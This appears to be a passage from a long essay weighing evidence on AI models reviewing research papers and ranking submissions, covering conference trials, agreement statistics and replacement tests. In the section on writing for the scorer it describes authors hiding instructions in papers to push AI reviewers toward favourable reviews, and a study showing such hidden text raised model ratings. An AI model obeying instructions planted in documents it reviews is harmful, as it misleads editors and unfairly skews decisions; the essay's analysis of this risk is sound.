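*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial at AAAI's 2026 conference. All 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and it didn't replace any human reviewers. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers would advance to a second round. Papers that advanced got more human reviews, and their authors could respond.

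The system ran GPT-5 through five stages, which looked for problems in the paper's story (its claimed contribution and why that matters), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check mathematics and results, and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

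The extra stages seem to have been worthwhile. Biswas and colleagues used a model to plant errors in papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions. The full system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, catching 45%. The significance stage alone caught 53%, so the system lost some of that stage's findings when it assembled the final review.

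Authors, reviewers and committee members could then fill in questionnaires about individual reviews. AAAI received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about each review from −2 to 2, and the AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. Their biggest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). On the other three criteria, respondents found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), to make technical errors themselves (0.22) and to give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

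Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% said that the AI review found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said that it missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. These answers are the pilot's most direct support for using both kinds of review. Authors were less convinced, with 34.4% agreeing that the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had left out and 37.6% disagreeing.

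All of these figures come from people who chose to respond. The 575 author responses about AI reviews can cover at most 2.5% of the papers, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer. Authors also gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher about reviews, which seems likely when many of them have just had a paper rejected, the combined figures make the AI reviews look better than they should. Biswas and colleagues also analyzed the two groups separately, and the differences were indeed smaller among reviewers and committee members than among authors.

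Respondents also knew which review was the AI's. People who dislike AI reviewing could mark it down, and people who expect software to be thorough but shallow might see just that. The label's overall effect is hard to know, but about 58% of respondents said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful, so the label may have helped the AI's ratings more than it hurt them.

Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it didn't. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group for judging whether those changes led to better decisions.

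### Criticisms that people missed

The AAAI survey mostly asked for impressions of whole reviews, while Kim and colleagues split reviews into single criticisms and had specialists check each one. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The human reviews came from the journals' own peer review. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same early versions of the papers, with access to any supplementary files and code, and could each raise up to five criticisms.

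A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and well supported. On the average paper, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the specialist considered best and 36.2% for the one considered worst. The other two models had slightly higher pass rates than the best human reviewer, but the differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, with 86.2% of its criticisms correct compared with 92.3%. Its pass rate was still higher because its correct criticisms were more often significant.

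The five-criticism limit may have helped the models, because it's easier to defend your five best objections than everything you noticed. The best human reviewers had no limit and produced about twice as many passing criticisms in total as GPT-5.2. In a later test, raising the limit to 15 didn't lower a newer GPT model's pass rate, but the judge was another model. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

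Of the AI criticisms, 26% matched nothing that any human reviewer of the paper had raised. The specialists judged 82% of these new criticisms correct, and 48% passed on all three counts. AI reviews averaged about four criticisms each, so an editor who added a model could expect roughly one new and useful point from every two AI reviews.

A second or third model adds much less. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different models, 21% of the pairs made the same point. The figure was 3% for pairs from two people and 5% for pairs from a person and a model. The gap between 21% and 3% overstates how much more the models overlap, because their lists were short and concentrated on the biggest problems. Criticisms that only one panel member raised made up 24% of the total for three models and 45% for three people.

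Kim and colleagues also worked out what different panels of three would have produced on the 53 papers that had three human and three AI reviews. The last column shows how many failed criticisms an author would have to read for each useful criticism that only one reviewer raised.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by one reviewer only | Useful and raised by one reviewer only | Failed criticisms per useful one |
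|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 2 people, 1 model | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 person, 2 models | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 models | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that models should complement human reviewers instead of replacing them. The table supports this when the choice is between three people and three models. But it also shows that replacing one of the three people with a model caused no measurable loss and gave authors fewer bad criticisms to read. An editor who is short of reviewers could reasonably see this as an argument for partial replacement. The table doesn't include three people plus a model, which is closer to what AAAI did.

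It also understates the value of the all-model panel. If two reviewers spot the same serious flaw, neither criticism counts as "useful", even though the author learns about the flaw. An editor may find such agreement especially helpful, since a problem that two people found independently is more likely to be real.

The specialists' comments show some of what people add. The most common complaint about the models, in 54 of 260 comments on weaknesses, was that they were unfamiliar with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The specialist replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps this material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments were about excessive demands, and 37 were about false claims that a paper had left something out. Claude wrote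 that an air pollution study hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation.

The models did better at tedious checking. Specialists praised them for catching statistical problems and for reading the authors' code, which one specialist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long. On a mixed panel, the model can read the code, and a physicist can dismiss the complaint about CERN in a few seconds. That complaint may go unchallenged if all three reviewers are models.

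### Comments on the human reviews

A model can also help a panel without reviewing the work itself. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used one to comment on human reviews before authors saw them (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). Their system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks, but didn't suggest new criticisms. If a reviewer called an experiment "toy", the system might prompt the reviewer to name a realistic test for the authors to run. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

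Unlike the AAAI pilot, this was a randomised trial. Of 44,831 reviews, about half were eligible for comments, and 18,946 received them, at about 50 cents each. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of those in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 18% of those they received. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure probably overstates the average benefit, because the sample included only reviews by reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

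The reviews improved, but the trial found no clear effect on the papers' outcomes. Reviewers' average scores changed no more in one group than in the other. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the comment group and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the group sizes, the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to three extra percentage points.

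A later experiment also found little effect on decisions. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with the organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, to randomly assign some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Reviews were 5.5–7% longer under the permissive policy, and the committee members overseeing the reviews rated them very slightly higher. Average scores were nearly identical (3.31 and 3.32), as were acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%).

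Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the comparison less clean. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. But 91.5% of the permissive group had used an LLM, so the two groups still differed greatly in LLM use.

The models in these trials may still have affected decisions. A conference has room for a limited number of papers, so better reviews should mainly change which papers get in, and the acceptance rate could stay the same even if half the programme changed. To test whether a model improves the choice, organisers would need to give the same papers to two committees, one with the model and one without, and compare their choices with some later measure of quality. NeurIPS has already run two-committee experiments without a model, so such a test is possible,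 though expensive.

### Improving a paper and deciding whether to publish it

Turner distinguishes two jobs of peer review, helping authors improve a paper and helping an editor decide whether to publish it. The second includes deciding whether a sound paper matters enough for a particular journal. Turner sees this as a judgment about what a field should read, and would therefore leave it to an accountable editor.

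The distinction helps explain why people can find AI reviews useful yet rarely change their minds because of them. An author can benefit from one good suggestion in a review and ignore nine poor ones. An editor has to decide how much each problem matters and compare papers that have different problems. A review that overemphasizes minor issues is a nuisance to the author, but it could seriously mislead an editor who takes it at face value. Weak big-picture judgment, the most common written complaint about AAAI's AI reviews, also matters much more for choosing papers than for improving them.

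Organisers can also offer model feedback that plays no part in the decision. ICML and the theoretical computer science conference STOC let authors try a Google tool on their papers before submitting to their 2026 conferences. According to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35.4% of those with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Turner says the psychologist and journal editor Paul Bloom ran a paper through Claude after submitting it to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejecting it and running two more studies, and Bloom wished he had used Claude before submitting.

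The two jobs overlap when a model finds an error that both the author and the editor need to know about, such as a main proof that is wrong. The case for adding a model is therefore strongest where work can contain checkable errors, as in mathematics or statistics. A short story can't be wrong in the same way, so few of the benefits AAAI's respondents described would carry over to a fiction contest.

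One reply to all this is that if an extra review changes only 13.8% of evaluations, it may not be worth having. In model fees it obviously is. At under $1 a review, that comes to less than about $7 for each changed evaluation. It's also unclear that 13.8% is low. Discussion among grant reviewers, which takes far more of their time, moves only an estimated 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. (A changed evaluation is a smaller thing than a changed decision, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

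The larger burden is on people's time. AAAI's respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long. If five people spent five minutes reading each one, they would have spent about 9,600 hours in total during the pilot. The burden would be greater at a journal, where authors have to answer every point, as Li warned. AAAI didn't require this. An editor could avoid much of this by keeping the AI review private and passing on only the points that a person has checked, though checking them also takes time.

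Li wants expert reviews to be free of AI influence, but suggests that journals consider automatic comments like ICLR's, which go to the reviewer instead of the author and don't require a response.

An editor can also save time by skipping long AI reviews of submissions that both the readers and the model rank near the bottom, since a review is unlikely to change the decision. A detailed review is more useful for submissions near the cutoff, where one overlooked error could decide the outcome. Since three readers miss about 32 of the best 50, some very good submissions will be well below the cutoff. If the model puts a story in its top 50 and the readers rank it 300th, the editor could ask a fourth person to read it.

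## The case for keeping the judgment with people

If a model puts a story in its top 50 and readers rank it 300th, someone has to decide which ranking is right. Advocates of human judgment think a person should always make that decision, and some, like Li, want expert reviews to be entirely free of AI influence. Many don't mind models checking statistics or helping authors improve a draft. They object to using a score to choose work, and some of their objections would apply even if the model's scores matched the panel's perfectly.

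### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

A model's score of 6.8 gives a writer no reasons to dispute, even if the panel would have given the same score. With a panel, a writer whose story finished 51st might ask the editor why. If a panelist complained that the narrator couldn't have known about the letter, the writer can point to the page where the narrator finds it, and the editor can look again. The editor may not invite a panelist who makes several mistakes like that back next year.

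The editor could ask the model for reasons too, but the reasons may reveal little about the judgment. A model can write a long review and give a score that has no visible connection to what experts thought. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared human reviews with reviews by GPT-5 and two models from the Llama and Qwen families. All three models wrote much longer reviews than the human reviewers. Yet Llama's scores for ICLR papers correlated at −0.01 with the average human score, and Qwen's correlated at 0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero.

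The best reply is that many panels give thin reasons, or none. The human ICLR reviews in the same comparison averaged 454 words and varied widely in length, so many were probably little more than 200 words long. A year earlier, the system that checked ICLR reviews for vague or mistaken criticisms had commented on nearly 19,000 of them. Authors usually don't know who their reviewers are. Many contests send losing entrants only a form letter, so those entrants would lose no explanation if a model did the ranking.

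This reply is convincing about anonymous readers, but less so about the editor. At a journal, reviewers advise and a named editor decides, and Turner also wants the editor to be accountable. An editor who has read the story and can explain the choice is accountable even if a model suggested it, while one who can cite only the model's score of 6.8 can't defend the decision or notice that it was a mistake. This accountability depends on the editor having time to read the story and actually reading it.

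### Past taste and unusual work

A model that learns from past selections also learns the preferences behind them, including any that an editor would like to drop. Gong and colleagues raised this worry about their own journal-trained models, but they found only that a model's standard goes out of date. Their test can't show much about how the models treat unusual work, because every pitch came from a published journal article. A better test would use submissions that panels rejected and that later proved important, but these are hard to collect because a lot of rejected work disappears.

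philosophybear, whose contest experiment is some of the best evidence for replacement, warns against making a model the only route to readers. A small calculation shows why "only" matters. Suppose an odd story appeals to one reader in five, and the author sends it to ten magazines, each of which gives it to three readers and accepts it if at least two like it. Each magazine has about a 10% chance of accepting the story, but there is about a 67% chance that at least one of them will. If all ten magazines rank submissions with the same model, and the model dislikes the story, the author can keep sending it out forever. A single magazine that adopts a model does far less damage, because the author still has nine others to try.

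Human panels can be hard on unusual work too. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers evaluated 15 medical research proposals and gave systematically lower scores to the most novel ones. Averaging adds to the problem, because a story that gets 9, 5 and 4 ranks below one that gets three 7s, even though only the first has a reader who loves it.

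Editors who worry about this could let each reader pick one story regardless of its average score, and could do so even when a model ranks the stories, as long as the ranking doesn't fill all 50 places. Entrenchment is therefore a good argument against letting one model choose everything everywhere, but a weaker one for using an ordinary panel of three, which has a similar bias and, from what has been measured so far, possibly a stronger one.

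### Writing for the scorer

Authors try to please whoever judges their work, and some cheat. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews in 17 research papers, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. One co-author defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot.

Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are We There Yet?* that hiding text in a paper raised the ratings that models gave it and made their reviews less like human ones. Using a simulation, they estimated that manipulating 5% of reviews could push 12% of the top 30% of papers out of that group. They tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate. Editors can also search for text that a human reader wouldn't see, so this is one of the easier kinds of cheating to catch.

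Authors who openly write in a style that the model prefers are harder to deal with. *Style over Substance?* (2026) examines linguistic bias in LLM reviewers, using 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores differed from the average of the human reviewers by about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, while a human reviewer's scores differed from the average of the others by about 1.7. The paper points out that a model can agree this well with people and still systematically favor certain kinds of language.

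A judge can also do well on this measure by giving every paper a middling score, since that will rarely be far off. Claude looked less impressive at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. Given one of each, it would have ranked the accepted paper higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those authors also had no reason to write for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an editor announces which model will score the submissions, authors can keep revising their drafts until the model's score stops rising. Scoring 20 drafts with philosophybear's method would cost $10, at 50 cents an essay. Authors can't test 20 drafts on the actual panel. Some revisions would improve the work, as when the Google tool found gaps in theory papers. But if most authors keep revising until the model gives them an 8, the score will no longer separate good stories from bad ones, even if it used to match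 the panel closely.

People game human panels as well. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes researchers who arranged to review one another's papers favourably. Contest entrants get their friends to vote for them. But these schemes need accomplices, who may expose them. They also tend to work on one panel at a time, whereas a style that a popular model overrates would help a writer at every magazine that uses the model.

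An editor could keep the choice of model secret and change it every year. This would make rehearsing harder, but writers would be even less able to dispute a score, since they wouldn't know which model gave it. Human panels face a similar trade-off, and anonymous reviewing is the usual compromise.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Suppose a panel and a model both reject a paper, the panel because the method needs too much computing power to be useful, and the model because the paper lacks a comparison with an older method. If the authors add the comparison and resubmit, the model may now accept the paper while the panel's objection still stands.

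Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) looked for differences of this kind in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* They sampled 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, of which the conference had accepted 100 as talks (orals), accepted 100 as posters, and rejected 100. They matched the groups by topic, so that a model couldn't score well just by favouring certain subjects, and removed any sign of the decision. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and no web search. The reviews cost about $300 in total.

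| Median score (0–10) | Rejected | Posters | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, averaged for each paper | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models tended to score accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but unlike the human reviewers, none of them separated the talks from the posters. The models also never used the ends of the scale, 0 and 10. Gemini's scores were especially high, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8 ("accept, good paper").

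The comparison favours the human reviewers in two ways. Each human figure is an average of several reviews, while each model gave only one review and had to choose from six permitted scores, so a small difference was less likely to appear in the model scores. More importantly, the human scores helped to decide which papers got talks, so they were almost certain to match those decisions to some degree. A second human panel might not have separated the groups either, since the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 barely agreed on which papers deserved talks or special mention.

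The sample may also be smaller than the study reports. The published test statistics don't fit 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but they fit 100 and 50 very well. If those are the real numbers, an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one 79% of the time with GPT-5.4, 75% with Claude and 69% with Gemini, compared with 92% for the human average, counting ties as half. A smaller sample would also make the study more likely to miss a modest difference between talks and posters.

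To compare the reasons given in human and model reviews, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez split the reviews into individual weaknesses and used software to group these into 14 themes by meaning. Many weaknesses, such as limited experiments and weak theory, appeared in both kinds of review. Model reviews more often cited missing comparisons with existing methods, while human reviews more often cited how much computing a method needed. These totals across many papers don't show whether a model and a panel that rejected the same paper did so for different reasons, but they make it likely that this happens fairly often.

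Human reviewers often make different points about the same paper. In the reviews that Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared, two people rarely made the same point, and a person and a model did so at least as often. But human reviewers vary in what they emphasize, so an author who meets one reviewer focused on missing comparisons will probably meet another who isn't. A model that reviews 1,000 submissions will bring the same emphasis to all of them. An editor who knows that the model gives too little attention to computing costs can add a line about them to the prompt, but someone first has to notice the problem by comparing the model's reviews with people's.

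### Choosing between research proposals

The strongest evidence for keeping the judgment with people concerns research that nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, an experienced researcher would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

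The researchers' preferences, or labels, came out of a long process that began with 93 proposals people had written for a research fellowship. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have led to these proposals, then added some questions of their own and discarded others, which left 45. Opus wrote new proposals in answer to each question, and the final set contained three per question, or 135 in total.

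Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher first scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and said how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for an hour per 15 proposals, and everyone revised their own scores but did not have to agree.

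Baig and colleagues then looked for pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after the discussion and the scores were at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. The team limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 available. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Each label is therefore one confident researcher's opinion after talking to one colleague, who may have disagreed, and not a panel mean.

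The human figure of 77% comes from checking the labels against the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The two proposals in a pair could come from different questions with different raters, so their scores often had to come from two different researchers. That probably makes 77% a slight underestimate. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

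Fable 5's 60% is far below what a perfect judge would score, even though a perfect judge wouldn't reach 100%. Suppose each researcher, independently of the others, has probability *p* of picking the proposal that researchers in general would prefer. Two researchers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and setting this equal to 0.77 gives a *p* of about 0.87. A model that always picked the generally preferred proposal would therefore match about 87% of the labels, or somewhat more if the confident researchers who supplied the labels were also better judges.

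The set of 92 pairs is too small to rank the models, since a five-point lead amounts to fewer than five pairs. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored just above that range, and the other 18 models scored within it. If all 19 had been guessing independently, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that at least one reached 60%. Still, Fable 5 probably wasn't just lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

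It is large enough to show a gap between the models and the researchers. For Fable 5 the gap is 17 points, with a plausible range of about 4 to 30. The true range is wider, because the same proposals appear in several pairs. For most of the other models the gap is bigger and much harder to attribute to chance. Two of the models that scored near chance, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the leading models on general tests of carrying out tasks, so doing well on those tests evidently doesn't make a model good at this task.

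Some of the failures occurred because the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' written explanations suggested that the question had determined their choice 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 pairs with the same question right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs, or about three pairs each.

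This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to use models, because the written explanations helped to locate a mistake and a change to the prompt partly fixed it. Showing the models examples of past preferences was less successful, helping some, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, including Opus 5. Their explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. This is a small example of the entrenchment worry, since a model learns to reward particular researchers' favourite methods instead of recognising good ideas.

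In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the test was unfair because the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. An author replied that a good reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time at least as well as a staged discussion, but conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. These limits gave neither the researchers nor the model much chance to form a considered opinion.

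The way the proposals were produced may have been a bigger disadvantage for the models. Opus wrote 80 first drafts for each question, and several rounds of selection, largely by Opus itself, cut them to three. This probably removed most of the differences in quality that a model could detect. That may partly explain why ordinary models did so much better on the management pitches, where they picked the one from the higher-ranked journal more than 77% of the time. An editor's submissions usually vary more than these proposals did. But they may vary less as more authors use a model to choose between their ideas and polish drafts, and a model's score would then become less useful even if nobody was trying to cheat.

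Human judgment looks less reliable in *TASTE* when we look at the pairs that didn't make the final set. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched another researcher's only 53% of the time. Afterwards the figure was 49%, so discussion didn't improve agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the first researcher was strongly confident. In the other 288, it was about 45%, no better than chance. A funder has to choose between those proposals too, and the researchers showed no sign of a shared judgment on them that a model could have failed to match.

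## How much agreement with experts is enough

No one can agree with all the experts when the experts disagree with one another, so a figure for how well a model agrees with experts means little without a figure for how well the experts agree among themselves. People often choose the wrong figure for agreement among experts, usually one that makes the model look better than it is.

### Why the average is an easier target

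Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.5 with the panel mean, while any two readers correlate at only 0.4. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a typical reader, because averaging cancels some of the taste and chance in individual readers' scores. Anyone, including another reader, would therefore correlate better with the panel mean than with a single reader.

The fair comparison is with an extra reader who faces the same target. If readers correlate with one another at *r*, an extra reader's expected correlation with the mean of *k* others is

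*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*))

If any two readers' scores correlate at *r* = 0.4, one reader's scores will correlate at 0.48 with the mean of two other readers, 0.52 with the mean of three and 0.59 with the mean of ten. The correlation never rises above 0.63, however large the panel. So a model that correlates at 0.5 with the panel mean does slightly better than an ordinary reader if the panel has two members, but clearly worse if it has ten.

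The opposite mistake is to correlate each of the three readers with a mean that includes that reader's own score. This raises the human figure from 0.48 to 0.77, and almost any model will look bad next to it. The editor can avoid both problems without a formula by leaving out one reader at a time. The editor correlates reader A and the model each with the mean of B and C, then does the same for the other two readers.

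### GPT-5 Pro and The Unjournal's experts

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with paid experts at The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of working papers in economics and other social sciences but doesn't accept or reject the papers. The experts rate each paper on seven criteria, including overall quality, by giving its percentile from 0 to 100 among serious recent work in the same area. GPT-5 Pro got the PDF and the same rubric in a single prompt and wrote an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving its scores.

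On 45 papers, GPT-5 Pro's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.517 with the human mean, while two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.432 with each other. Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that this comparison favours the model, because the human mean combines scores from an average of 1.9 experts per paper. After correcting for this, they estimate the model's correlation with a single expert at 0.444. GPT-5 Pro therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

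That result is respectable but very uncertain. The true correlation behind the 0.517 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.70, and the correlation between two experts anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66. The data are consistent with the model being much worse than an expert or much better. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.1 between the two correlations would take several hundred papers.

The human figure also depends on which pairs of experts are counted. A scatter plot in the same study gives 0.38 instead of 0.432. The plot shows 45 pairs, including three for any paper that had three experts, while the 0.432 probably comes from one pair for each of 37 papers. If 0.38 is more accurate, GPT-5 Pro did slightly better than an ordinary expert would have.

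GPT-5 Pro looks worse on ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which takes account of the distances between scores, than on rank correlation, which uses only the order of the papers. Its Pearson correlation with the human mean was 0.342, compared with 0.565 between two experts, even though the mean is easier to predict than one expert's scores. This gap could be due to chance too, but it fits the central compression that Klotzbücher and colleagues found in GPT-5 Pro's scores. A model can put papers in roughly the right order and still miss how much better or worse a few of them are than the rest.

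The table gives the rank correlations for each criterion. The third column applies the formula for an extra reader to the experts' own figures.

| Criterion | Two experts | Extra expert and human mean (expected) | GPT-5 Pro and human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
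| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Open science | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 Pro agreed with the experts less than an extra expert would on claims and evidence. Its biggest leads over an extra expert were on global relevance and open science, where the experts barely agreed, and those leads may not be real. If two experts truly correlate at 0.13 on global relevance, a judge that captured their shared signal perfectly would correlate at only about 0.47 with the human mean, so GPT-5 Pro's 0.43 would be close to the maximum. It's more likely that the 0.13 is too low by chance. On open science the experts showed no agreement, so a model had no shared judgment to match.

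GPT-5 Pro also scored papers 6.4 points higher than the experts did overall, but 17 points lower on open science. These differences would matter to an editor who used a fixed pass mark.

The Unjournal chooses papers it thinks could be important, and GPT-5 Pro may have seen some of them in training, so an editor with ordinary new submissions might get different results. Klotzbücher and colleagues ran the model only once per paper, and averaging several runs might have raised its correlations a little.

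### Two tests for replacing a rater

Replacement tests are meant to give editors a pass mark, which even a fair comparison of correlations doesn't provide. They check whether a model could replace one rater on a panel without making the panel's judgments much worse.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the idea of leaving one person out into a test with a yes-or-no answer. The test sets one rater aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that rater is closer to everyone else's scores. Suppose three readers give a story 7, 5 and 6, and the model gives it 6. Setting aside the first reader leaves scores of 5 and 6, and the model's 6 is closer to them than the reader's 7. Setting aside the third reader produces a tie, since that reader and the model both gave the story 6, and the tie counts as a win for both.

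The test then compares the model's share of wins with each rater's. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters. The test makes an allowance for how much cheaper the model is, so the model's share of wins can be lower than a rater's by up to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers or students, and 0.2 for experts. When there are no ties, a model can pass against experts by being closer on just over 40% of the items.

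The test is most lenient when the raters are experts, because experts cost the most and replacing one saves the most money. But an expert's mistakes can also do the most harm, and an editor with only 50 places may want a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the user can justify, and mention the consequences of errors as one possible justification.

The test was run on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied even within one task. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on colour but struggled with shape. An editor who wants separate scores for style and originality should therefore test the model on each.

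A weak judge can pass a test of agreement with experts when the experts give most items the same score. Experts rated machine-written summaries for consistency with the original text and gave 89% of them a 5 out of 5. Mistral, a small model, passed on this criterion, apparently because it also gave mostly 5s. Across all the criteria for those summaries, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. An editor who accepts 5% of submissions has a similar problem, because a model that rejects everything will agree with most readers most of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores.

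The test also requires a record of who gave each score, and each rater should have judged at least 30 items. Most conferences don't meet that minimum. At ICLR 2026, for instance, reviewers wrote about four reviews each.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement in November 2026. Their AltRA-Test ignores who gave which score and works as follows:

1. Collect at least three human scores for each item, plus one from the model.
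2. Draw items at random until the sample is as large as the original set, allowing the same item to come up more than once.
3. For each item drawn, pick three of its human scores at random. Make a second set of three by swapping one of these for the model's score.
4. Measure agreement across all the items, once for the all-human sets and once for the mixed sets. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.
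5. Check whether agreement in the mixed sets is lower by more than a permitted margin.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several hundred times. The model passes if it stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repeats.

The margin is

*c* × (*k*꜀ / *k*) × (1 − *R*)

where *R* is the agreement among people and *k* is the number of scores in each set. The constant *c* is the extra disagreement the editor will tolerate, as a share of the disagreement that already exists. Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1, which they set using panels of three, so *k*꜀ is 3. The fraction *k*꜀ / *k* shrinks the margin for larger panels, because swapping one member out of ten has less effect than swapping one out of three.

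If three readers agree at 0.40, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.60, or 0.06, so agreement in the mixed panel has to stay above 0.34. The margin would be 0.03 for six readers with the same agreement, and 0.01 for three readers who agreed at 0.90.

The model can fall short of a reader by more than the 0.06 drop in agreement, because one of the three pairs in a mixed panel still consists of two people. If the model and the readers spread their scores in the same way, the model agrees with each reader at about 0.31, compared with 0.40 between readers. That seems acceptable for a judge that costs a few cents.

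When readers agree at only 0.2, as they often do in peer review, the margin rises to 0.08, and a model could stay within it while agreeing with each reader at little more than 0.08. Such a model would find about 5 of the best 50 submissions by itself, compared with about 11 for one reader. An editor can make the test stricter by choosing a smaller *c*. Setting it to 0.05 would require the model to agree with each reader at about 0.14 or better, though the test would then need more submissions to pass a good model.

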